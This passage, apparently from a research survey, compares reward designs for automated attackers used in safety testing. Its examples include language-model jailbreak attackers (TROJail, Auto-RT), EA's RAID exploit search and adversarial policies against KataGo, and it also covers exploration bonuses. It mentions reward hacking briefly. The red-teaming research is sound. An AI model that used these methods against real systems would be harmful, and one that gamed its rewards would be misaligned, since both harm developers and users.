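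The distance heuristic was on in both versions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it caused the repetition. A reward for closeness might well favour a pedestrian who walks straight at a car, but an attacker rewarded only for success might have settled on the same easy failure. The other kinds of failure appeared with the heuristic on, which indicates that a distance heuristic doesn't necessarily prevent a wider search.

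Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, replaced one per-step reward with another but did not test a version without one. Their attacker controlled the cars around a self-driving car on a simulated highway. One version received a reward based on the gap to the car ahead, and the other relied mainly on a classifier trained on people's judgments of danger. In one of two traffic set-ups, the classifier raised the median share of unsafe moments in a failure from 21% to 32%. They also report more diverse failures, but they mean that the share of unsafe moments varied more, which could happen even if every crash were of the same kind.

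*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) has the best-controlled experiment, which tests a mobile factory robot. The attacker sets a simulated worker's walking speed and turning rate and tries to make the robot hit the worker. A collision has a risk score between 100 and 200. While the robot is moving without touching the worker, the score is e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in metres, so it is about 0.37 at one metre and 0.05 at three.

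Huck and colleagues trained the same PPO attacker with two rewards. One equalled the risk score at every step. The other was zero until the end of the attempt, when it equalled the highest score reached. They also ran a worker that moved at random but avoided walls. They tested three starting positions with three robot set-ups, and ran every combination three times with up to 20,000 attempts per run. They sorted the collisions by direction, speed and whether the robot's laser scanner had reacted, which gave nine possible types, or eight for a robot without a scanner. The table adds up the types found in each setting.

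| | Paid at every step | Paid only at the end | Random worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three settings without a scanner | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Six settings with a scanner | 37 of 54 | 38 of 54 | 35 of 54 |

Rewarding the attacker at every step made almost no difference to the number of types it found. In the six settings where a difference was possible, the per-step attacker found more types in two, the end-only attacker found more in three, and they tied in one. The per-step reward did seem to make the attacker somewhat less successful. The end-only attacker caused more collisions than the random worker in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the per-step attacker in 19. Huck and colleagues also report reward hacking with the per-step version.

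This is evidence against a large narrowing effect, but it is weaker than it looks. The end-only reward still gives partial credit for closeness, so neither attacker learned from success alone. The count also doesn't reflect how often each type occurred. An attacker that caused one type of collision thousands of times and every other type once would get the highest possible count. Huck and colleagues say that the trained attackers tended to converge on certain unsafe behaviours. Since a random worker found nearly as many types, much of the attackers' variety may have come from early exploration, before either reward had much influence.

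### Dense and sparse rewards in network defence

Two studies of network security compare rewards on a much larger scale, although their agents defend networks instead of attacking them. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses a simulator called Yawning Titan, set up as a line of connected computers. A scripted attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks with 90% probability at each step, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network, restore a computer or, in some versions, place a decoy.

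Bates and colleagues trained defenders with PPO on networks of 2 to 50 computers, with 25 runs per setting. The dense reward subtracted 1 point per step for each compromised computer. The sparse positive reward gave 1 point for each step that ended with no computer compromised, and the sparse negative reward subtracted 1 point only when every computer was compromised. Because these rewards have different scales, they scored all the defenders by the average number of compromised computers, including any that the defender restored before the step ended. These are the results for 50 computers, where lower is better.

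| Who moves first, and are there decoys? | Sparse positive | Dense | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, no decoys | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| Attacker, decoys | 0.90 | 12.53 | 22.84 |
| Defender, decoys | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |
| Defender, no decoys | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker compromises a computer in 90% of steps whatever the defender does. Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward reached that score at every network size. The dense reward produced better results only when the defender moved first, without decoys, on networks of ten or more computers. In that setting, a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time, so the defender rarely receives the sparse reward.

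*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) extended the comparison by adding random turn order, a reward that combined the two sparse ones, a dense reward with penalties for certain actions, and a second training method, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). With decoys available, PPO defenders averaged 2.00 compromised computers under the combined sparse reward, 2.69 under the sparse positive reward and 6.29 under the plain dense reward, across all network sizes and turn orders. The ranking was the same with DQN, at 1.12, 1.48 and 3.80.

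Bates and colleagues tested whether the successful rewards worked because they were positive while the others were negative. On a network of ten computers, they subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward and added a constant to the dense one, which changed the sign of each reward but not its structure. With the attacker moving first and no decoys, the shifted sparse reward still led to the best possible 0.90 in all 25 runs. The shifted dense reward led to 1.49, close to the original 1.57.

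The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulator with 13 computers in three subnetworks. PPO defenders averaged 1.29 compromised computers with the sparse positive reward and 1.41 with the simulator's standard dense reward. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse-trained defenders did worse, with 3.11 compromised computers compared with 2.02, although Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards lead to less risky defenders. The attacker also disrupted the main server 0.28 times per episode against the sparse-trained defenders, compared with 0.03 times against the dense-trained ones. But the sparse-trained defenders kept the attacker out of the more privileged computers much more often.

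How much of this applies to attackers depends on how often they succeed. A defender starts with a clean network, which is already its goal, and a good defender can collect the "sparse" reward at all 100 steps of an episode. Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards work if they match the goal and the agent encounters them often. A success-only reward for an attacker matches the goal if the judge is reliable, but the attacker will encounter it often only against a weak target. Against such a target, extra rewards may add little except bias. An attacker facing a well-defended target is more like the defender that moved first without decoys, which learned better from the dense reward.

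These studies also replaced the sparse reward with the dense one, so part of the gap could come from a change in the goal itself. A designer who shapes an attacker's reward normally keeps the success reward and adds progress rewards to it.

Neither study measured range, and a defender doesn't need much of it. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward spent all 100 steps restoring computers. Those trained on the dense reward varied their actions more, spending about 88 steps restoring and 12 placing decoys, but got worse results. A single response that always works is ideal for a defender but not for an attacker meant to reveal weaknesses, so the reward that produces the best defender may not produce the most useful attacker.

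### Attackers built on language models

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, found that adding process rewards raised a language-model attacker's average success rate against one target from 65% to 78%. They did not report the range of attacks found by the attacker trained on the outcome alone.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *Auto-RT*. They trained attackers against ten language models with and without an extra reward for partial success. The extra reward raised the success rate on all ten models but made the strategies more alike on seven, though the average similarity between strategies rose only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.60. On another measure, the extra reward seemed to widen the range of strategies. After each model had been defended against the first round of strategies, the attackers with the extra reward did better in a second round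 on all ten.

These two results can both be true because the second measure is itself a success rate. A stronger attacker scores higher on it even if its strategies are no more varied. The comparison also doesn't test intermediate rewards, since the extra reward arrived with the final verdict, not during the attempt. Both versions of the attacker appear to have included a penalty for repetition, which could have hidden some of the narrowing.

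### What a clean test would need

No published experiment appears to have trained the same attacker twice, once on success alone and once with an added intermediate reward, and reported the range of attacks found each time. Tava's success-only runs provide useful measures of that range and a baseline for how much narrowing to expect without intermediate rewards. But each of those attacks is a single message, so there is no earlier step at which to reward progress. The test requires an attacker that works over several turns, against a target that doesn't change during training.

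Four versions of that attacker would separate the main explanations:

| Reward | What it would help to identify |
|---|---|
| Success only | Narrowing that happens anyway |
| Success plus a progress reward | The total effect of the added reward |
| Success plus the same progress measure in potential-based form | Whether the effect depends on credit that the attacker gets to keep |
| Success plus a bonus of the same size and frequency, paid at random | Whether any extra reward has the same effect, whatever it is for |

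The random bonus matters because even a meaningless bonus can produce large updates under GRPO when every attempt fails. The training method would also have to credit individual steps, since the potential-based reward cancels out when the method compares whole attempts.

Researchers could build a target with several known weaknesses that are equally easy to exploit. They could reward progress toward one weakness in half the runs and toward another in the rest. If the exploit the agents used most often changed with the reward, the reward would be the cause of that change. Because researchers would know the weaknesses in advance, they would also avoid arguments about whether two attacks use the same strategy.

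The researchers should measure the range of exploits both in the log of all successful attempts and in the final attacker, because an attacker can find an exploit early and later abandon it. They should compare the versions both after the same number of attempts and at the same success rate. Otherwise, a progress reward that only speeds up learning could appear to cause narrowing.

Another useful test is to close the exploit the attacker uses most after training and see how quickly it finds another. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test in which children aged four to six looked for a goal in a virtual maze, either with or without a trail of small rewards leading to it. The researchers later blocked the best route, and the children had to find the goal again. In the early data, children with the trail explored less, but they did no worse once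 the route was blocked. Trained attackers may well be less flexible than children, but the result suggests that an agent's habits don't fully show what it could do if it had to change them.

A test like this would need many runs. In Tava's three success-only runs, the most common strategy family's share of successes had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23 runs of each version, or roughly 90 for all four. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three runs, but it suggests that researchers who ran each version once or twice could easily mistake luck for an effect of the reward.

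## Which test agents have settled on one exploit, and what moved them off it?

Electronic Arts (EA), a video-game company, trained the same attacker 20 times with the same reward against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In all 20 runs, the attacker ended up scoring in one of two ways. Attackers trained against the Go program KataGo also settled on a single trick. EA moved its attackers off these exploits by withholding the reward for strategies they had already found, while the KataGo researchers changed KataGo so that the trick stopped working.

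### Twenty runs, two ways to score

EA's human testers look for weaknesses that let players score too easily, and they have to look again whenever developers change the goalie. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (July 2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues gave part of this job to an attacker that controls one forward against the goalie. It has most of a human player's controls and acts only once every five frames, so that a person can copy what it finds.

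The attacker earns a reward for each goal, plus intermediate rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for each shot's scoring chance, which the game calculates. The training method, soft actor-critic, encourages exploration by favouring high-entropy policies.

Nine of the 20 attackers learned to take a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned a backhand from the right. The near-even split suggests that the two exploits were worth about the same and that each attacker learned one or the other by chance. Attackers must have been much less likely to learn any other strategy. If the other strategies had a combined chance of more than 14% per run, the chance of seeing none of them in 20 runs would be less than 5%.

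Fuchs and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning optimizes for the best solution, so it keeps finding the same few when those clearly get more reward. But none of their runs removed the intermediate rewards, so nobody knows how much these contributed to the repetition. They could have favoured some exploits over others. Later attackers learned to score without shooting, and such a goal presumably gets none of the reward for shots. The two shots the attackers favoured may also be the best ones against this goalie.

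### Paying nothing for a known exploit

Fuchs and colleagues' remedy, RAID, trains a series of attackers:

1. Train an attacker until it reaches a 90% scoring chance or goes 50,000 training steps without improving.
2. Let the best version of it score 100 goals, and record the average shot position and the most common shot type.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the attacker scores less than 10% of the time.
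4. Train a new attacker from scratch with the same reward, but pay nothing for strategies similar to those on the list. Then repeat from step 2.

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same shot type from positions no more than 2 metres apart. If the list contains a backhand, another backhand from 1.5 metres away earns no reward, but a backhand from 3 metres away or a snapshot from the same spot as the listed backhand earns the full reward. The 10% threshold in step 3 keeps weak strategies off the list because the attacker may have been stuck in a local optimum, and a later attacker might make the same shot work.

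In ten rounds, which took 14 hours on a single PC, RAID found both of the original strategies and eight more. The 20 ordinary runs found only those two, and took between 16 and 152 minutes each, or between 5 and 51 hours in total. Because RAID kept the intermediate rewards for new strategies, those rewards can't have made the other eight impossible to find, although they may have made them less attractive than the first two.

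A longer series of 30 rounds took 48 hours and had diminishing returns. All of the first ten attackers passed the 10% threshold, but 11 of the next 20 did not, and the last 11 rounds added only three strategies.

When Fuchs and colleagues first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiments used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. This is good evidence that RAID finds problems that matter to a developer. However, the study doesn't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so we can't tell what share RAID recovered. A person still has to decide which strategies are exploits and which are legitimate ways to score.

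### What the similarity rule can miss

RAID summarizes each attacker by its average shot position, which works badly if the attacker shoots from more than one place. If an attacker takes half its shots from each of two spots 5 metres apart, the average lies 2.5 metres from both, so the next attacker can copy either shot and still collect the full reward. Something like this happened in one of the ten-round series, where about a third of the eighth attacker's shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around their average.

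The rule also depends only on how an attempt ends. Two attackers might use different decoy movements to beat the goalie but finish with the same kind of shot from the same place. RAID would treat these as one strategy and would not reward the second. In practice, the rule still produced some variety earlier in the attempt. Two attackers that shot from almost the same position, one with a backhand and one with a snapshot, approached it from opposite sides.

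Fuchs and colleagues had set up the list to record a strategy only when the attacker shot the puck, so it missed the goals scored without a shot until they fixed the bug. They remark that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

More general definitions of similarity have problems too. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) also trains one policy at a time. Each new policy πₖ maximizes its expected return subject to a minimum difference from every earlier one:

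D(πₖ, πⱼ) ≥ δ for all j < k

D can be any measure of difference between policies, so it doesn't have to involve shots or goals. But the obvious choice, KL divergence, would push each new policy towards low entropy. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) points out that some other measures compare the actions that policies take in the same state, which encourages different trajectories only indirectly. A hockey attacker could score well on such a measure by moving its stick differently on the way to the same shot. EA's rule is cruder, but a tester who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can understand it and change it, for instance by widening the circle to 4 metres.

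### The Go program that passed too early

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used its network to predict its replies.

These attackers had no intermediate reward. Their goal was to win, and Wang and colleagues recorded the winning margin without explicitly optimizing it. The attackers' software is based on KataGo's, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo's search adds a smaller reward for the final margin. Even if the attackers inherited this reward, it depends on the final score, not progress during the game.

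An attacker that starts with a random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so Wang and colleagues trained theirs with a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. The attacker first faced an early version of KataGo and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. It could also learn from defeats, because KataGo's training method has the network predict things besides who wins, such as who will own each point on the board.

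The first attackers won by exploiting the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker claimed a small corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, which estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, passed before capturing those stones. The attacker then passed too, and KataGo lost most of its territory under the computer scoring rules because the stones were still there.

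According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers changed KataGo so that their attackers would not "get stuck" on this exploit. The patch forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside territory that is certainly its own. The old attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a completely different exploit. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually did not detect the danger until it was too late.

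KataGo gets stronger when it searches more positions before each move, and the two exploits differed greatly in how well they coped with this.

| | Passing exploit | Ring exploit |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo during training | Unpatched, no search | Patched, search rising to 131,072 positions per move |
| Attacker's win rate without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Attacker's win rate with search | 15% at 8 positions per move | 95.7% at 4,096 positions per move |
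| Training cost in GPU-days | 20 | 2,223 |

The new attacker also won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, so the patch had not created the weakness. The first attackers had missed this far more serious problem, most likely because a much easier exploit was already winning nearly every game. They had settled on one exploit without any intermediate reward.

The patch alone may not have moved the attacker off the passing exploit, because the curriculum changed too. That exploit fails against even modest search, so a curriculum with more search might have forced a change without the patch. Stronger opponents did change the attacker's strategy within the second training run. After about 220 million steps, it was winning by capturing large groups that were often not rings. From about 270 million steps, it relied mostly on capturing rings. It learned to set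 traps deep enough to beat an opponent that searched only towards the end of the run, at around 500 million steps.

### Repairs that attackers worked around

The passing patch blocked an entire strategy, but the ring exploit was much harder to repair. Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attacker was setting up a ring. The existing attacker soon stopped winning. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

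In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated this cycle nine times. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker further against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time when it used enough search. But every new attacker still used rings, varying their size, their location and the stones inside them. The last one won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

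One reason for the repetition may be that each attacker continued from the previous one, which already knew how to build rings. In a separate experiment, Tseng and colleagues took a much earlier version of the attacker, from before it learned the ring exploit, and trained it against a newer KataGo. It found that KataGo would needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. This exploit won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. But another attacker that started from the same early version, and trained against the KataGo from the nine rounds, learned to build rings again.

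Repairing the target can also narrow the search. One attacker trained against a repaired KataGo made nearly the same shape inside its ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repairs left fewer weaknesses, so the attacker needed a narrower attack to win consistently. In Tava's language-model experiments, by contrast, updates to the target seemed to delay narrowing.

### Withholding the reward or repairing the target

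When a developer wants a list of exploits, withholding the reward takes less work than fixing each exploit before looking for the next. EA's attackers needed about an hour and a half per strategy over the first ten rounds, and nobody had to fix the goalie between rounds. Because the game doesn't change, every exploit on the list works against the same version.

To repair the target, an engineer must understand the exploit well enough to block it, and the repair may have side effects. The patched KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with search, which suggests a small loss of strength, though Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong. The patched version also keeps playing when a game is clearly over, which frustrates human opponents.

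The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. The patched KataGo can't pass in these positions, which in one example turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. An attacker that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. A developer who patches a target only to keep the attacker searching may therefore collect exploits that don't work on the real product.

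On the other hand, a repair doesn't require anyone to define when two exploits are similar. Suppose ten strategies on RAID's list depend on the goalie reacting too slowly to a certain movement. RAID counts them separately, but fixing the reaction would stop them all and show that they shared a cause. A repair that is too narrow leaves variants working, as happened with the rings. A similarity rule that is too narrow likewise rewards more versions of a known exploit, while one that is too broad can hide a different exploit that looks the same.

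With either method, it is hard to confirm that an exploit is gone. Fuchs and colleagues warn against using the old attacker as a test, because even a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make it fail. A new search that doesn't find the exploit doesn't prove it is gone either, since their two series each found strategies that the other missed. They recommend that human testers try the exploit by hand. KataGo's defenders had the same problem, because an attacker that had stopped winning could recover with more training.

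Developers can also combine the methods. Before the search begins, a tester can add to RAID's list the exploits that the studio knows about but can't fix yet, as well as shots that players are supposed to score with. The attacker then searches for other exploits.

Fuchs and colleagues leave attackers that write text to future work. The similarity rule would be much harder to write for such attackers. If the rule used distance between embeddings instead of distance in metres, an attacker might earn the reward again by applying a known trick to a new subject, or miss the reward for a new trick because it tried the trick on a familiar subject.

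## How do count-based and novelty bonuses work, and when do they fade?

RAID trained a new attacker from scratch for each strategy it added to its list. A count-based bonus instead works within a single training run, adding a small reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus can lead an attacker to exploits it would otherwise miss, but it shrinks with each try and soon stops giving the attacker a reason to keep using them.

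### Optimism about rarely tried actions

The usual bonus is

β/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a given state and β sets the size. With β = 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 after the first try, 0.1 after the 25th and 0.05 after the 100th.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain the idea with a row of slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. After N plays of a machine, the agent knows its average only to within a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The agent adds this margin to the average it has observed and plays the machine with the highest total, a strategy known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The chosen machine is close to the best if its margin is small, and the agent learns something from playing it if the margin is large.

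For tasks with several steps, the agent's estimate of an action also includes what it expects to earn afterwards:

Q(s, a) = average reward + γ · (expected value of the best next action) + β/√N

Strehl and Littman set β high enough that, with high probability, no estimate ever falls below the true value. They then prove that the agent acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. They don't want the agent to sample everything forever, because that would waste what it has learned.

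Suppose exploit A succeeds 60% of the time and exploit B 50%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the agent knows these rates and always picks the exploit with the higher sum of success rate and bonus. With β = 0.5, its attempts divide like this:

| Total attempts | Attempts with A | Attempts with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 981 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 9,977 | 23 |

After 25 attempts with B, its bonus is 0.1, which only matches A's advantage. A still has a tiny bonus of its own, so the agent never tries B again. In general, the bonus stops offsetting an advantage of Δ after (β/Δ)² tries, so doubling β raises the limit from 25 to 100. For two single-step exploits, Strehl and Littman's formula would give a β of about 2.4 if the agent learns from at most 1,000 tries of each and accepts a 5% error probability. That would raise the limit to about 560 tries.

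The exception is when A and B succeed equally often. Even a tiny bonus then favours the one with fewer tries, so this agent would keep alternating. A real agent can only estimate success rates, and for an exploit that works half the time, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5/√N, the same size as the bonus. Chance errors in the estimates can therefore outweigh the bonus for a while.

Group-relative scoring can also undo the fading. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences between bonuses count as much as large ones. A faded bonus loses its influence only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

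### Counting things that never repeat

Counts help little when an agent almost never sees the same state twice. If an attacker writes a new text every time, every attack has a count of N = 1 and gets the same bonus, so the attacker learns nothing from the bonus.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace the count with an estimate that takes similarity into account. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each state based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of observations. Solving the two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

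N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For a state seen twice in 100 observations, ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 3/101, or 0.0297, so the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2, the same as the actual count. If the agent reaches a state it has never seen, but the model has been trained on many similar ones, the model might give the new state a probability of 0.02 that rises only to 0.021 after training on it. The pseudo-count is then about 20, so the agent gets a small bonus even though the state is new.

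Bellemare and colleagues tested this on the video game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true count, even though the cars were in different positions on each crossing. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are better for ranking states by familiarity than for measuring how familiar each one is.

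In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to travel through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so it fell from 0.5 for a completely new state to about 0.05 once the pseudo-count reached 1.

The density model determines what counts as familiar. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tried a more powerful neural network as the density model, and notes that the theory requires a model whose learning slows over time. If the model keeps learning at a constant rate, ρ′ − ρ stops shrinking, the pseudo-count stops growing, and the bonus never disappears.

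### Prediction error as a measure of novelty

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty without counting visits. RND uses two neural networks. The target network starts with random weights and never changes, while the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's error, which is usually large for unfamiliar states and falls as the agent returns to them.

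The target network's arbitrary output only gives the predictor something to learn, so the remaining error shows how much the predictor has trained on similar states. Burda and colleagues' RND agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations and occasionally finished the first level.

RND's bonuses can be inconsistent because they depend on how two neural networks happen to behave. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, a 2025 follow-up, trains the predictor on random samples instead of one fixed output, so that the bonus's convergence can be calculated. The calculation assumes that samples for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

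### Noise that never becomes familiar

Other prediction-error bonuses reward an agent when it fails to predict what will happen next. Such an agent can get stuck watching random noise. Suppose a screen shows +1 or −1 at random. The best guess is 0, which has a squared error of 1 every time. The bonus fades elsewhere as the rest of the environment becomes predictable, but the agent still gets the full bonus for watching the screen.

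Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and some have demonstrated it by putting such a screen in a simulated maze. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who ran into it by accident while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes on the screen supplied the noise. An attacker that earns a bonus for replies it can't predict could have the same problem with a chatbot that samples its answers at random. It may settle on questions that make the chatbot ramble, even if none of the answers is a failure.

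RND is less vulnerable because its target network always gives the same output for the same image. But an RND agent can still pursue unhelpful novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that had used up the easy bonuses began to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

### Losing the way back

The opposite problem is that a bonus runs out before the agent has finished exploring. Yuan (2022) points out in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that count-based and prediction-error bonuses both shrink as the agent revisits states, and that once they reach zero, they no longer give the agent a reason to explore.

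Suppose an agent finds a corridor with a door at each end. It explores the left side for a long time, passing through the corridor on every attempt, and never opens the right-hand door. By the time exploring the left side no longer earns a bonus, the corridor's bonus is gone too. Entering the room behind the right-hand door would still earn a full bonus, but an agent that learns only from rewards it has received gets no signal from a room it has never entered. Training may also have changed its policy so much that it rarely approaches that door.

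Strehl and Littman's agent avoids this problem by keeping a model of the whole environment and recalculating every estimate from it, so the high value of the untried door spreads back along the corridor. This is practical only when the agent can list all the states. Go-Explore instead stores the actions that lead back to each promising point.

A language-model attacker could have the same problem when a strategy takes several turns. If it has made the opening moves hundreds of times without completing the strategy, those moves no longer earn a bonus, even though the later moves still would.

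### Bonuses that start again with every attempt

An *episodic* bonus resets its counts at the start of each attempt, so it doesn't fade over training. Yuan describes Never Give Up, which combines an episodic bonus with a lifelong one based on RND. The episodic part rewards the agent for reaching many different states within one attempt, even if it reached the same states in earlier attempts. An attacker that raises the same ten topics in every ten-turn conversation would get the full episodic bonus each time.

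Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested how episodic bonuses interact with other rewards. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it also had to remember where the path went. One bonus, E3B, rewards every step according to how unfamiliar the observation is within the attempt. The other, NovelD, pays only on the first visit to a place within an attempt, and only if that place is sufficiently novel compared with the one before. These are the success rates for agents with one type of memory network, RetNet, averaged over ten runs:

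| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Success, minus a small penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Success, plus 0.1 for each step of real progress | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Success, plus a tiny reward for returning to known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

The penalty was less than 0.01 per step and didn't change the best policy, but it stopped every agent without a bonus from succeeding. Adding either bonus fixed this. The bonuses also made up for the misdirected reward in the last row. But where the progress reward already guided agents well, E3B hindered them, probably because it rewarded unfamiliar squares at every step.

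These results suggest that a novelty bonus is most useful to an attacker when its progress reward is misleading or missing. But under the success-only reward, agents with two older types of memory network improved only from 14% to between 17% and 19%. Malegaonkar and colleagues measured whether agents found a path, not how many different solutions they found.

### Finding the best exploit or finding many

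In Strehl and Littman's theorem, an agent explores until it can act almost optimally, then mostly stops. This suits an agent with one job to do well, since a bonus that never faded would keep distracting it. But a tester also wants results other than the best policy.

A fading bonus can still help a tester who saves every successful attack. Suppose one exploit succeeds 60% of the time and nine others succeed 50% of the time. Under the same rule as before, 1,000 attempts would include 829 with the best exploit and about 19 with each of the others. The log would contain nine or ten successes for each weaker exploit, enough for a developer to examine, even though the attacker would use almost nothing but the best exploit by the end of training. This assumes that the bonus counts exploits rather than wordings, and that the attacker can already carry out all ten.

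To keep the weaker exploits in use, the bonus has to depend on the attacker's recent behavior rather than its whole history. In the example with A and B, B received 11 of the first 100 attempts. If the designer reset the counts after every 100 attempts, B would keep getting about 11% of attempts throughout training, and the average success rate would be 58.9% instead of 60%.

A density model that learns at a constant speed has a similar effect. If it moves 1% of the way toward each new observation, an exploit's pseudo-count is 99 times its recent share of attempts, so the bonus rises again when the attacker tries that exploit less often. This is considered a defect in the theory of pseudo-counts, but it would be useful to a tester.

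### Putting a novelty bonus into potential form

A bonus that doesn't fade can change which policy is best, and many designers want to prevent that. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues published potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method for converting almost any novelty bonus into a potential-based reward. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of an attempt. On that step it receives no bonus and loses all the bonuses it has collected, adjusted for the discount.

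Suppose an attempt has four steps, γ = 0.9, and the first three steps earn bonuses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The deduction on the last step is

0.5/0.9³ + 0.2/0.9² + 0.1/0.9 = 1.04

This deduction is worth 1.04 × 0.9³ = 0.76 when discounted to the start of the attempt. The three bonuses, discounted the same way, are worth 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.081 = 0.76, so the deduction cancels them.

To see why this is a form of potential-based shaping, let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the attempt. The bonus at step t is then

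F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

This already has the form γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, with Φ_t = −U_t. Only the final potential has to change to meet their boundary condition. That condition requires that the action at step t not affect the expected leftover, γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t, where N is now the number of steps in the attempt. Forbes and colleagues set Φ_N = −U₀/γ^N. The leftover at step t is then minus the discounted sum of the bonuses from earlier steps. The agent has already collected those bonuses, so its next action can't change the sum.

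The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Count-based bonuses and RND meet this requirement, unlike *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for keeping its future options open.

The deduction comes late so that the agent can follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that the deduction cancels them. But a large deduction on the last step can teach the agent that finishing is bad. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction averages zero.

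Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In the setting where the bonus distorted the task most often, agents with the plain bonus needed 6.07 million training steps to converge and then took 62.0 steps per attempt. Agents with the averaged version of PBIM needed 1.26 million training steps and then took 51.2 steps per attempt. Agents with no bonus, or with the version that doesn't subtract the average, hadn't learned the task by the end of training.

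### Where the conversion breaks down

Long attempts cause trouble because the final deduction must grow to offset the discount. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first of 1,000 steps requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large on the last step. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that agents with PBIM never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, which they attributed to these very large deductions. They ran each version only once, but the result is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

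Subtracting each bonus soon after the agent receives it avoids the explosion, but removes most of the encouragement to explore. Even the best delay tested, a single step, led to lower scores than unmodified RND. When the bonus was instead reduced steadily to zero by the middle of training, scores fell sharply as it approached zero and never recovered, so these agents apparently still needed it.

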